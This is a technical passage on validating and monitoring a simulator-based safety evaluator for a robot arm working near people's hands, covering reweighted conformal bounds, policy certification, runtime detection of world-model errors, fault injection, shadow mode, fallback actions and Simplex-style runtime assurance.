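They ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved. For calibration they drew 500 transitions with a preference for small movements and set a bound meant to contain 90% of errors. For testing they drew 10,000 with an equally strong preference for large movements. Larger movements tended to have larger errors, so the bound was too low:

| Strength of the shift | Coverage without reweighting | Coverage with learned weights | Effective sample size |
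|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The weight of a calibration case with state s and action a is

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

The first factor measures how much more often the robot is in state s now than during calibration. The second measures how much more often the new controller chooses action a in that state. Weighted conformal prediction then uses the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases. To be cautious, it also counts the new case as having infinite error.

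Suppose 80 of the arm's 100 reaches under the old controller were slow and 20 were fast, while 20% of its reaches under the new controller are slow and 80% are fast. Dividing the new frequency by the old gives each slow reach a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each fast one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If every fast reach has a larger error than every slow one, the ordinary 90% bound covers all the slow reaches but only about half of the fast ones, so it covers roughly 60% of reaches under the new controller. The weighted bound for a new fast reach is the second-largest of the 100 errors.

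This bound now depends mostly on 20 reaches, which the effective sample size reflects:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) ≈ 31

The 100 reaches have an effective sample size of about 31, meaning they are about as informative as 31 equally weighted reaches. In Mittal and Gupta's strongest shift, 500 draws had an effective sample size of 73. Capping the weights at 5 raised that to 125, but coverage dropped to 83.8% because the cap gave the large movements too little weight.

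In practice, nobody knows the exact weights. Mittal and Gupta estimated them by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, which requires the new states and actions but not their outcomes. Coverage can then fall below 90%, but by no more than the mismatch between the estimated and the real new conditions. In their experiment the mismatch was under 1%, but they had constructed the shift and given the classifier the one quantity that defined it. A real change of controller alters many quantities at once, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the probabilities needed for such weights are hard to compute in high dimensions. The calibration and test draws also came from the same 192 transitions, so the experiment provides little evidence about new recordings.

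The predictions covered only one step, a quarter of a second. The action ratios multiply over a two-second reach of eight steps. If each action in a recording is twice as likely under the new controller, that recording's weight reaches 2⁸ = 256, and a few recordings dominate the result. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state has the same range of outcomes as before, which a new gripper or a wet bench could change.

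Reweighting can't correct for actions the old controller never took. It is therefore a poor defence against a planner that searches for errors, because the planner's choices may resemble almost nothing in the old data. The gate's effect on which states the arm reaches is also hard to estimate in advance. The arm only gets into the new states once the gate is active, so the team would first have to run the arm with the gate active over foam hands.

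### Certifying each new policy on real data

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use reweighting to decide whether a new policy may run at all. Their method, Dejavu, starts with a baseline policy that already operates safely on the real system. A simulator trains a candidate to replace it. Before the candidate controls anything, Dejavu uses the baseline's real recordings to estimate how much harm the candidate would cause. Each recording τ gets the score

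X(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ × min(ρₜ, ρ_max) × cₜ

Here cₜ is the harm at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later harm less weight. For each action up to step t, Dejavu divides the candidate's probability of choosing it by the baseline's. The product of these ratios is ρₜ, so harm counts for more if it followed actions that the candidate is more likely to choose than the baseline. The cap ρ_max keeps any single recording from dominating the estimate.

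The average score estimates the candidate's expected harm. A betting method like the one described earlier turns the scores into an upper bound U, and the candidate passes if

U + allowance for harm after the recordings end ≤ ℓ

where ℓ is the permitted average harm. As before, the team can stop collecting recordings as soon as the candidate passes.

Repeated tests give more chances for a mistake, as with the 20 paths. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed error budget among all future tests. The first test gets half the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the total never exceeds the budget. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, with another 2.5% allowed for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. Under the method's assumptions, the probability of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the limit is then at most 10%, however many updates follow.

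The simulator plays no part in this calculation. A bad one produces candidates that are unsafe or only just safe, which fail the test or need more real data to pass. It therefore affects the cost but not the guarantee, which rests on other assumptions:

- Harm per step has a known maximum, and the product of the ratios never exceeds the cap.
- Nobody trains or selects the candidate using the real data that will test it.
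- The first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The recordings are independent, and the real system's physics and starting conditions don't change.

The baseline's actions must also vary enough to include everything the candidate might do. If the arm's controller always makes the same reach in a given situation, its recordings can't be used to certify a different reach.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu in simulation on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazard zones, and a grid of icy tiles. The "production" system that stood in for reality was also simulated, with different physical parameters from the training simulator. Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu kept to its limit on unsafe deployments and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly on the production system earned the most but often deployed policies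 that broke the limit.

The cap took effect in these runs, contrary to the first assumption. On average, the capped weights retained 80%, 92% and 98% of their full value in the three tasks. Capping makes a candidate look less harmful than it is, so the good results don't confirm the formal guarantee.

"Safe" here means that average harm stays below a limit, and showing that a policy meets a strict limit takes a lot of data. Suppose the arm's limit is one harmful reach in 10,000, with each reach counted as one step. With the settings from the experiments, the paper's formula requires over 200,000 harmless reaches to certify the first candidate. A direct test requires only 29,956, but the untested candidate has to move the arm during the test. To apply Dejavu to a gate, the team would have to treat the controller, evaluator, gate and fallback action as one policy.

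### Which changes call for new validation

A change can affect what the robot does, what happens when it does it, or both. Reweighting can only deal with the first.

| Change | Effect on the old evidence | New validation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, including a longer search | Different candidates reach the evaluator, and the search may find errors that earlier tests missed. | Execute the selected actions over foam hands, using the full search. |
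| Policy | States and actions occur in different proportions. | Reweight the old cases if they include enough similar actions; otherwise run new trials. |
| Gate threshold | Different actions pass, and the arm stops in different places. | Recalculate the verdicts on stored cases, then run new trials with the gate active. |
| Robot hardware | The same command may produce a different motion or force. | Compare the simulator with the robot again, then repeat the verdict tests. |
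| Workplace | People, objects, lighting and surfaces differ. | Check the validity domain and collect new cases there. |

Even a stricter threshold requires some new trials. If the team raises it from 18 to 20 cm, the evaluator will still reject every stored unsafe reach it rejected before. But the arm will stop more often, possibly halfway across the bench, and the planner will try more paths before one passes.

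The amount of new testing depends on what the change can affect. If the team fits softer gripper pads of the same size and weight, the old measurements of the arm's path through free air probably still apply, but the friction and contact tests don't, and neither does any verdict that depends on whether the mug slips.

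## Can the robot detect during operation that its simulator is wrong?

A team can only revalidate after a change it knows about. Suppose one of the arm's motor drivers develops a fault, and the arm starts to move 1.5 times as fast as commanded. Nobody has touched the planner, the gripper or the bench, so nobody plans new tests, and the simulator keeps predicting the old speed. The arm may still be able to detect the error while it works, using one of three signals:

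| Signal | When the robot has it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several learned models disagree about what an action will do | Before the action | Errors that all the models share because they learned from the same recordings |
| The learned safety value falls faster than it should from one step to the next | One step after the action | Errors of the simulator that trained the safety value |
| The sensors show something other than the simulator predicted | One step after the action | A first mistake that already does the damage, and anything the sensors don't register |

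### Disagreement among models

A team can train several models on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point. The models usually make similar predictions where there are many recordings, but their predictions differ where there are few, because the starting point has more influence there.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) used this to improve the latent safety filter, which approves an action if the learned safety value V of the predicted next state is high enough. In the paper's example of how that filter can fail, a world model had no recordings of a car entering a forbidden region. When it simulated a drive into the region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so the filter would have rated the drive as safe.

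Their filter, UNISafe, adds four steps:

1. A group of small models, called an ensemble, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action. Each model gives a mean and a spread.
2. The filter computes the disagreement u = H(all predictions pooled) − average H(single prediction), where H is the entropy, a measure of spread.
3. Conformal prediction on held-out recordings sets a threshold ε for u.
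4. The filter treats any transition with u above ε as a failure, by replacing the failure classifier ℓ(z) with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. It then learns V from this stricter definition.

The subtraction in step 2 separates uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. If every model makes the same prediction, that a nudged block will slide somewhere between 1 and 3 cm, the outcome is uncertain but u is zero. If one model predicts almost exactly 1 cm and another almost exactly 3 cm, u is large. Because of step 4, the filter also rejects actions that would leave the robot unable to avoid an unpredictable situation.

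The conformal guarantee limits how often familiar recordings trigger a false alarm, but not how many unfamiliar situations go undetected. In a simulated car task without any recordings of the failure region, UNISafe classified 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 57%. A detector that looked only at the predicted state, and not the action, classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, because a wrong prediction can look familiar.

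They also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter supervised the same controller from 1,000 starting positions:

| Result | No filter | Original latent filter | UNISafe | UNISafe, without separating chance from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 58% | 68% | 72% | 54% |
| Failure | 41% | 30% | 20% | 18% |
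| Unfinished | 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| Actions replaced by the filter | 0% | 7% | 38% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the original filter, but it intervened about five times as often. The version in the last column failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing the block game Jenga, using a world model trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. They caution that a world model can still be wrong in situations the ensemble classifies as familiar, and that the ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

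### A safety value that checks itself

A second way to look for errors is to compare the safety value with itself one step later. Suppose V is 0.5 for the state an action should lead to. If the robot takes the action and the value comes out at 0.3, the earlier estimate was too optimistic by 0.2. A filter called ACoFi collects these shortfalls and adjusts its threshold to them. Cao and Bansal, who compare it with their own filter in *When World Models Lie*, write the shortfall as

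s = max(Q(z, a) − R, 0)

Q(z, a) is the value expected when the robot takes action a in latent state z. R is the updated estimate of that value, calculated from the failure classifier's output and the value of the next state. If R is better than Q(z, a), s is zero.

This detects an internally inconsistent safety value. But V is trained on runs inside the world model, so if the world model has the wrong speed, Q and R both depend on that speed and can match even when both are wrong.

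### The slippery car

Cao and Bansal tested these signals on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. They trained the world model on 1,500 drives at normal speed. In the test, the car entered a slippery zone at step 10 and from then on moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted.

With UNISafe, the disagreement among the models hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The models had all learned from drives at normal speed, so they made the same mistake. ACoFi's shortfall stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Its safety value indicated that the car was getting safer, so the threshold didn't adapt and the car crashed.

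The difference between the predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal's filter, which uses this difference, steered the car away in time.

The comparison shows only one drive per filter, so it can't be used to estimate how often disagreement fails in this way. The researchers also mapped disagreement over the car's positions at several headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the slippery zone, so the low disagreement wasn't specific to that drive.

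### Checking the assumptions of a proof

Comparing predictions with sensor readings can also show whether a formal safety proof still applies to the real machine, because the proof covers only the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that proving a bouncing-ball model safe doesn't make any car safer, even if the model's file is renamed "car".

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method that derives the necessary checks from the model itself. Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the net inflow f, in litres per second, at least once every ε seconds. In the model, the content changes at exactly the rate f, and the controller may choose only

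−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

A computer proof shows that the tank then never overflows. For this tank, the checks amount to two questions:

- Before the valve moves: is the chosen f within the permitted range?
- At the next measurement, t seconds later: is the new content x + f × t, with t no longer than ε?

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9, and the controller acts every 2 seconds. It may choose an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.5 and the sensor shows 9.8 litres after one second instead of 9.5, water is entering from a source the model doesn't include, such as a stuck valve. The proof no longer applies, and ModelPlex triggers a fallback action.

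The theorem prover generates the checks along with a proof that they are correct. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a safety model for self-driving cars, explains that a passed check means the verified model could have produced the change that the sensors measured. The safety proof therefore covers the new state too.

When a check fails, the guarantee is weaker: Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback keeps the system safe only if there is a known limit to how far reality departs from the model. For example, if the stuck valve adds 0.3 litres per second, there is time to open the drain, but if a burst pipe adds 10, the tank overflows before the next measurement. Without a known limit, the fallback is only the earliest possible attempt to reduce the damage.

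The earlier example proof for the arm assumed that no disturbance pushes the gripper more than 0.4 cm off its predicted position in one step. The check compares each measured position with the one predicted from the previous measurement. If each measurement can be off by 0.1 cm, the two errors together can hide 0.2 cm of a real push, so the alarm has to go off at 0.2 cm instead of 0.4 cm. The arm will then sometimes stop even though the assumption still holds. Sensors may also miss part of the state, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to such systems. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues produced verified checks and a controller as executable programs and tested them on ordinary robot hardware.

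All of this requires a model written as equations. A team that uses a world model because it has no equations for a bag of sweets can't derive checks this way and has no error limit to check against.

### An error radius that adapts

Cao and Bansal let the limit follow the errors that the robot observes. At every step, their filter does the following:

1. The encoder turns the new camera images into a latent state z. The filter measures the distance to the state ẑ that the world model had predicted, e = ‖z − ẑ‖, and stores it.
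2. From the stored errors, it chooses a radius q that should be large enough for the next error.
3. The world model predicts the next state under the proposed action.
4. The filter searches all latent states within distance q of this prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. It approves the action only if even this lowest value is above the threshold.

The radius in step 2 comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 for data whose distribution changes over time. Ordinary conformal prediction would set the radius once, for example so that it covers 80% of the errors in a calibration set. The adaptive version changes the percentage after every step:

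αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the share of errors that may fall outside the radius in the long run, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error fell outside it and 0 if it didn't. The step size λ controls how fast the method reacts. The next radius is the one that would have covered a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of the errors so far.

Cao and Bansal used a target miss rate α of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05. If αₜ is 0.2 and the error exceeds the radius (a miss), αₜ₊₁ falls to 0.16, and the next radius covers 84% of past errors instead of 80%. If the error stays inside (a hit), αₜ₊₁ rises to 0.21 and the next radius covers 79%. One miss lowers αₜ as much as four hits raise it, which keeps the long-run share of misses at one in five. After five misses in a row, αₜ reaches zero and the radius would become infinite. On a robot that makes 15 decisions a second, five misses take a third of a second.

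If the radius grew too large, the search would find latent states that correspond to nothing physically possible, and the filter would refuse every action. A cap, q_max, limits the radius to prevent this. The researchers set the cap by conformal prediction on whole calibration runs. Each run starts with the radius at the cap because the filter has no prediction errors to use yet, and the radius can shrink once predictions prove accurate.

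In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The worst state found in step 4 showed the vase toppling when converted back into an image. The original latent filter, which used only the predicted state, intervened after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

The search in step 4 allows for an error in the next state, but V still rates that state as if the world model were right about everything afterwards. In the slippery zone, for example, the filter allows for the car being further along than predicted, but then assumes it will continue at normal speed. A larger radius can only roughly make up for this. The search also follows the slope of a neural network downhill, so it may miss the true minimum.

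### Stalled arms and thrown tomatoes

In the vase task, Cao and Bansal compared their filter with the original latent filter, ACoFi and UNISafe. With only the world model's natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then created larger errors by halving or doubling the time step the world model assumed, or by feeding it images up to four steps old. With these errors, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures.

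UNISafe achieved this largely by leaving runs unfinished. Its models disagreed so often that it kept calling the safety policy, which repeatedly moved the arm into other unfamiliar situations, and the arm stalled. A stalled arm doesn't knock over the vase, and Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished run, unlike a failure, is reversible. That holds only for tasks where stopping is safe. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished under these conditions, because the task controller hadn't learned to continue after an intervention.

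For the hardware test, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a tomato outside the bin counted as a failure. The researchers had recorded successful and failed throws and replayed the commands with each filter switched on. They used 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions, so four filters made 480 runs:

| Condition | What changed | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
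|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Nothing | Many, with all four filters |
| Forceful throw | A sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter and with UNISafe; few with the other two |
| Delayed images | The world model received images ten steps old, or 0.67 seconds | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter; at least 50% fewer with each of the others |

UNISafe did well on forceful throws because its disagreement score detects unfamiliar actions, and the jerk was one. When images were delayed, every image and command looked familiar, and the score stayed below the threshold. The difference between prediction and observation, however, was high throughout and rose sharply when the dustpan began to tilt, because the delayed images didn't yet show the tilt.

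Each condition had only 20 failed throws, so a gap of 50% is at most ten throws. By the zero-failure bound, a filter that rescued all 20 could still miss up to 13.9% of such failures. The replayed commands also didn't react to the filter's actions. This favoured UNISafe because the arm couldn't stall as it had in simulation.

The signal also responds to harmless surprises. In one run, the error jumped when the arm gripped the dustpan and the tomato bounced around in it. Nobody can predict such bounces exactly, and they don't matter unless the tomato leaves the pan.

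The worst-case search takes extra time. Cao and Bansal's filter needed 39.59 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, while the other three filters needed between 17 and 18. At 15 decisions a second, each decision can take up to 67 milliseconds, so all four were fast enough. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 1.1 cm in the additional 22 milliseconds, and the safety margin has to include that distance.

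### What the coverage guarantee is worth

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps in a run of T steps whose error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

The last term accounts for starting without data, and it shrinks as the run gets longer. The two new quantities come from calibrating the cap. α_traj is the share of steps in a run that may exceed the cap, and α_cal is the share of runs in which more than α_traj of the steps may exceed it.

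With the settings from the tomato experiment, where both were 0.25, the bound is 0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, it allows 56% of the errors to exceed the radius, and a quarter of runs may do worse. The bound never drops below 45%, however long the run. With the settings for the vase task, it approaches 30% as runs get longer and holds for 95% of them. The filter may perform much better in practice, but the guarantee alone would not justify letting the arm move past a person's hand.

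Even a tighter bound would apply to prediction errors, not injuries. It counts all steps equally, so the errors could stay within the radius while the arm crosses an empty bench and exceed it whenever the arm is near the hand. V or the failure classifier may also be wrong about a state well inside the radius. The bound is valid only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can break this assumption, because its evasive movements may not occur in the calibration data. They describe their method as reactive and say it has no formal safety guarantee.

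"Reactive" means that the robot has to make an error before it can measure one. For example, the arm with the faulty motor driver moves at 0.75 m/s instead of 0.5. If the first camera image reveals the error, and the cameras and software take 0.2 seconds to put a stop command into effect, the arm travels 15 cm in that time and another 5.6 cm while braking at its usual rate. The simulator would have predicted 12.5 cm in total. The warning therefore helps only if the person's hand is more than about 21 cm away when the fault appears.

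Some simulator mistakes cause harm before the robot can detect them. If the simulator treats a thin glass as a steel cup, the gripper closes too hard, and the large prediction error appears only when the glass breaks. Observed error works best when a mistake builds up over several steps, as when a car drifts towards an obstacle or a vase starts to tilt.

### Can the warning come before the action?

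Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for signals that warn of a bad prediction before the robot acts on it. A hallucination, in their sense, is a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds:

- The model redraws an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. Shown a new maze, it put the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data.
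- The model ignores the action. An evaluator built on it would predict the same future for a straight reach and for an arc over the hand.
- The predicted scene drifts into something impossible, such as a ball in the video game Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

The researchers use three warning signals that need no labels or further training. The first measures how much the predicted latent state changes when it is converted into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the last stages of computing it. The third measures how much the prediction varies when it is repeated with different random numbers. The researchers divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three even when the prediction is good.

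Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the actual prediction error on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination mainly to gaps in the training data, and their other results support this. On ten completely new tasks, the re-encoding signal was 3.9. It fell to 1.0 after further training that included 50 recordings of human play from each task, and the predictions improved greatly.

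This result is good evidence that a robot can often detect a gap in its training data in advance. It doesn't show how many dangerous predictions a threshold would catch, because even with a correlation of 0.8, some bad predictions can have low signals. The study measured errors as differences between images, not as collisions, and was entirely simulated. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors.

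Warning signals computed from the model itself may also weaken over a long simulation. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that Cao and Bansal used for their car. On four simulated tasks, they had the model predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar states, then repeated the same actions in the real simulator. They also trained five extra models to measure disagreement.

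When runs started from unfamiliar states, disagreement among the five models was high at first, as it should be. Within a few steps it fell to the level of the familiar runs, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The researchers explain this by a pull towards well-known latent states. The simulated run drifts back to situations that are common in the model's training data, where all five models make similar predictions, although the real robot is in a different situation. Their evidence for this pull comes partly from plots of individual runs, which they call an observation, not a definitive finding. The mismatch between disagreement and error appeared in all four tasks. The world model also predicted systematically higher rewards than the same actions earned, a form of optimism bias.

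An evaluator should therefore not rely on low disagreement at the end of a long simulated run. It can instead record the highest disagreement during the run, or simulate a short stretch and start again from new images. When Berger and colleagues gave the model new observations at every step, the large errors from unfamiliar starting states shrank.

Early signals also cause false alarms, since a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar situation. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reduces false alarms by predicting failure only when observations remain unfamiliar for some time and the controller's actions also remain uncertain. The method monitors the controller, not a simulator, and it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods across five simulated and real environments. Requiring both signs is risky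 for a gate, because a controller can be certain of its action while the simulator is wrong about the result. A gate that refuses an action when either disagreement or the latest prediction error is high would catch more errors, but it would also refuse more safe actions.

No early signal can detect a change that leaves no trace in the robot's data. Before the arm moves, the images, joint readings and proposed command are the same whether the motor driver is faulty or working, so any calculation based on them gives the same result, however many models it uses. The fault can show only once the arm moves, so it is best to have the arm make a few fast test movements at the start of each shift, before anyone sits down at the bench.

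## When may the evaluator control the robot, and when must it lose that authority?

Test movements before each shift only help if the team has already decided what happens when one fails. That decision is part of deciding how much authority the evaluator has at any time. A cautious team grants authority in stages, so that an undiscovered error can do only limited damage. Each stage below has an entry test that the team must pass before the stage begins and an exit test that it must pass before the evaluator moves on.

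| Stage | What the evaluator does | Entry test | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Judges recorded runs | Frozen software; recordings that nobody used for tuning | Errors within the specification; an explanation for every wrong verdict |
| Injected faults | Judges live reaches over foam hands while engineers introduce faults | A written list of faults, each with a required response | The required response to every fault; enough correct refusals of unsafe reaches |
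| Shadow mode | Records verdicts on the working arm | Other safeguards that are sufficient alone; no link from the evaluator to the motors | A tolerable rate of false refusals; an explanation for every close pass |
| Refusal only | Blocks reaches that the other safeguards would allow | A tested fallback action | No harm from the fallback; error rates within their limits with the gate active |
| Release | Permits reaches that the other safeguards would bar | Evidence about exactly those reaches, which outsiders have checked | None: the power lasts until something triggers its withdrawal |

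A computer can replay thousands of recordings overnight, which exposes software crashes, mixed-up units and poor predictions before anyone switches on a motor. But a recording contains only the result of the action the robot took. If the arm went over the hand, the recording can't show whether the evaluator would have been right about going around it.

### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and check how the system responds. For the arm, the list might include these:

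| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| A camera keeps sending the same image | Refusal, because the image is too old |
| The tracking software places the hand 9 cm too low | Refusal, because the pressure pad's known position contradicts the camera |
| A motor runs 1.5 times too fast | A stop, because the arm isn't where the simulator predicted |
| The simulator crashes or answers late | A stop, because the gate treats a missing verdict as a refusal |
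| Someone installs an old version of the simulator | No approvals, because the version differs from the validated one |

A simulator crash is worth testing early because a crashed simulator can't send a refusal. If the gate blocks commands only when it receives a refusal, it will let every command through after a crash. The gate therefore has to require a fresh approval for each command. If an approval is late, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 cm for every tenth of a second the gate waits.

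Engineers should inject faults during reaches close to the limit, because the timing of a fault also affects how much the test reveals. If the real clearance is 9.5 cm and the fault places the hand 9 cm too low, the evaluator predicts 18.5 cm and approves an unsafe reach unless the contradiction with the pad stops it. The same fault changes nothing when the real clearance is 60 cm, and reveals little.

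If the evaluator passes tests on 50 faults drawn at random from those that really occur, the zero-failure bound supports the claim that it would handle at least 94% of real faults. A list of faults that somebody thought of isn't a random sample, so passing all 50 tests on it doesn't support that claim.

### What shadow mode leaves unseen

In shadow mode the arm does its normal work under its normal safeguards, and the evaluator's verdicts have no effect. What the team learns from a verdict depends on whether the arm completes the reach:

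| | The arm completes the reach | Another safeguard stops the reach |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator approves | The team sees whether the approval was right. | Nobody learns whether the reach would have been safe. |
| Evaluator refuses | The team sees whether the refusal was necessary, but not what the fallback would have done. | Nobody learns whether either refusal was necessary. |

Suppose the arm attempts 100,000 slow reaches, and a light barrier stops 1,000 of them. Of the 99,000 completed reaches, 11 come within 10 cm of a hand. The evaluator refused 10 of those 11, along with 1,990 reaches that were safe. The team has a good estimate of the false refusal rate, about 2%. Its estimate of the false approval rate rests on only 11 unsafe reaches, one of which the evaluator approved, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 36%.

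The evaluator also approved 700 of the 1,000 reaches that the barrier stopped. The barrier may have been too cautious, or many of the 700 may have been false approvals, and no amount of time in shadow mode can show which.

The same problem arises when engineers test automated driving software in cars driven by people. *Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation* (Wachenfeld and Winner, 2015) proposed letting the software drive a virtual car while a person drives the real one. Once the software brakes and the person doesn't, the two cars are in different places. Other drivers reacted only to the real car, so their reactions to the virtual one must be simulated. If an evaluator filled such gaps with its own simulator, the test would rely on the simulator it was meant to check.

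*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that observational data contain outcomes only for the actions someone took. Claims about other actions need explicit assumptions and, where possible, controlled experiments. For the arm, that experiment is to let the stopped reaches finish over foam hands.

Shadow mode also can't show the effects of a refusal, such as the arm freezing halfway across the bench or an annoyed operator loosening the threshold. The team first sees these effects when the evaluator can refuse actions.

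### The fallback has to be safe too

An evaluator that can only refuse looks harmless, because it never permits anything new. But it triggers the fallback action often. In the earlier example, the evaluator refused 590 of 10,000 actions, of which 95 were unsafe. Let h be the chance that an unsafe action injures someone, and q the chance that the fallback does. The evaluator prevents 95 × h injuries and causes 590 × q, so it helps only if

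q < (95 / 590) × h

If 1 unsafe action in 200 injures someone, the fallback's injury rate must be below about 1 in 1,240 uses. Showing this with a zero-failure test takes about 3,700 trials of the fallback, started from the speeds, loads and positions at which the gate would trigger it.

Stopping is usually safe for an empty gripper, but an arm that is pouring tea has to tilt the pot back first. Suppose tea flows at 40 ml per second, and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to stop the flow. Up to 28 ml will then run into the cup after the gate refuses an action. The gate may therefore approve the next moment of pouring only if the cup has room for the tea added in that moment plus another 28 ml.

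The same reasoning applies to any robot. The gate may approve an action only if every state that could plausibly follow is recoverable, meaning that the fallback would still work from it. The gate can then refuse any later action and still leave the robot a safe way out. If it approves even one action that leads to an unrecoverable state, refusing every later action may not prevent the harm. The range of plausible states has to account for the simulator's error, so the cup needs more than 28 ml of room if the flow estimate is uncertain.

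Ma and colleagues likewise argue that recovery must be judged against a specified backup controller. In their example, a humanoid robot carrying a load over ground that may be slippery might have to adjust its footing before it can wait, so it can't always stop immediately. They add that repeated waiting in traffic can lead to deadlock or make others behave less predictably. At the bench, a person who sees the arm freeze may reach in to take the mug.

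The fallback is also weaker if it depends on the model whose errors it is supposed to guard against. In the latent safety filter, the safety policy learned its evasive behaviour inside the same world model that the filter uses to evaluate actions. If that model is wrong about friction, the filter may approve an unsafe action and then respond with an evasive action that also fails.

### A simpler controller in reserve

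The Simplex design avoids this dependence. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes pairing a capable but complicated controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. Decision logic monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. This kind of design, in which a trusted monitor can override an untrusted controller, is called runtime assurance.

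For the arm, the complicated side contains the planner and the world model, and the plain controller only brakes. The switching rule needs the distance the arm travels before it stands still. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², this is

d(v) = 0.2v + v² / 10

At 0.5 m/s, d is 12.5 cm. Because the arm might be heading straight for the hand, the rule requires a distance of 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 cm at that speed. The arc over the hand has only 18 cm, which leaves 8 cm for stopping. Since d(v) stays within 8 cm up to about 0.34 m/s, the arm may perform the arc at no more than about two thirds of full speed.

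An engineer can check this rule on one page and validate it by measuring distance, speed, reaction time and braking. Because the rule is so simple, it can't detect a spill and it slows down arcs that would have been safe. If a team makes the world model part of the decision logic to fix these problems, the logic is no longer simple, and the team has to validate it as strictly as the evaluator.

### Releasing what other safeguards would bar

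If the evaluator can only refuse motion, the arm moves only when both the stopping-distance rule and the evaluator permit it. If the evaluator can release the arm, it can let the arm follow the arc at 0.5 m/s because it predicts that the arm will pass over the hand, not towards it. If that prediction is wrong, no other safeguard stops the arm.

The reaches that the rule would bar are also riskier than ordinary ones. Suppose 30% of them are unsafe, compared with 1% of all reaches, and the evaluator again misjudges 5% of safe reaches and 5% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 reaches that the rule would bar, it releases 665 safe ones and 15 unsafe ones. About 1 in 45 of the reaches it releases is therefore unsafe, compared with about 1 in 1,900 for the ordinary mix.

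To meet the specification's 1 in 10,000, the evaluator may wrongly release only about 0.022% of the unsafe reaches in this group. Showing that takes roughly 13,500 unsafe cases with no false approvals, compared with 299 under the ordinary mix. Shadow mode supplies none of these cases because the safeguards stop the reaches before anyone sees how they end. The planner will also propose more reaches of this kind once the evaluator starts releasing them.

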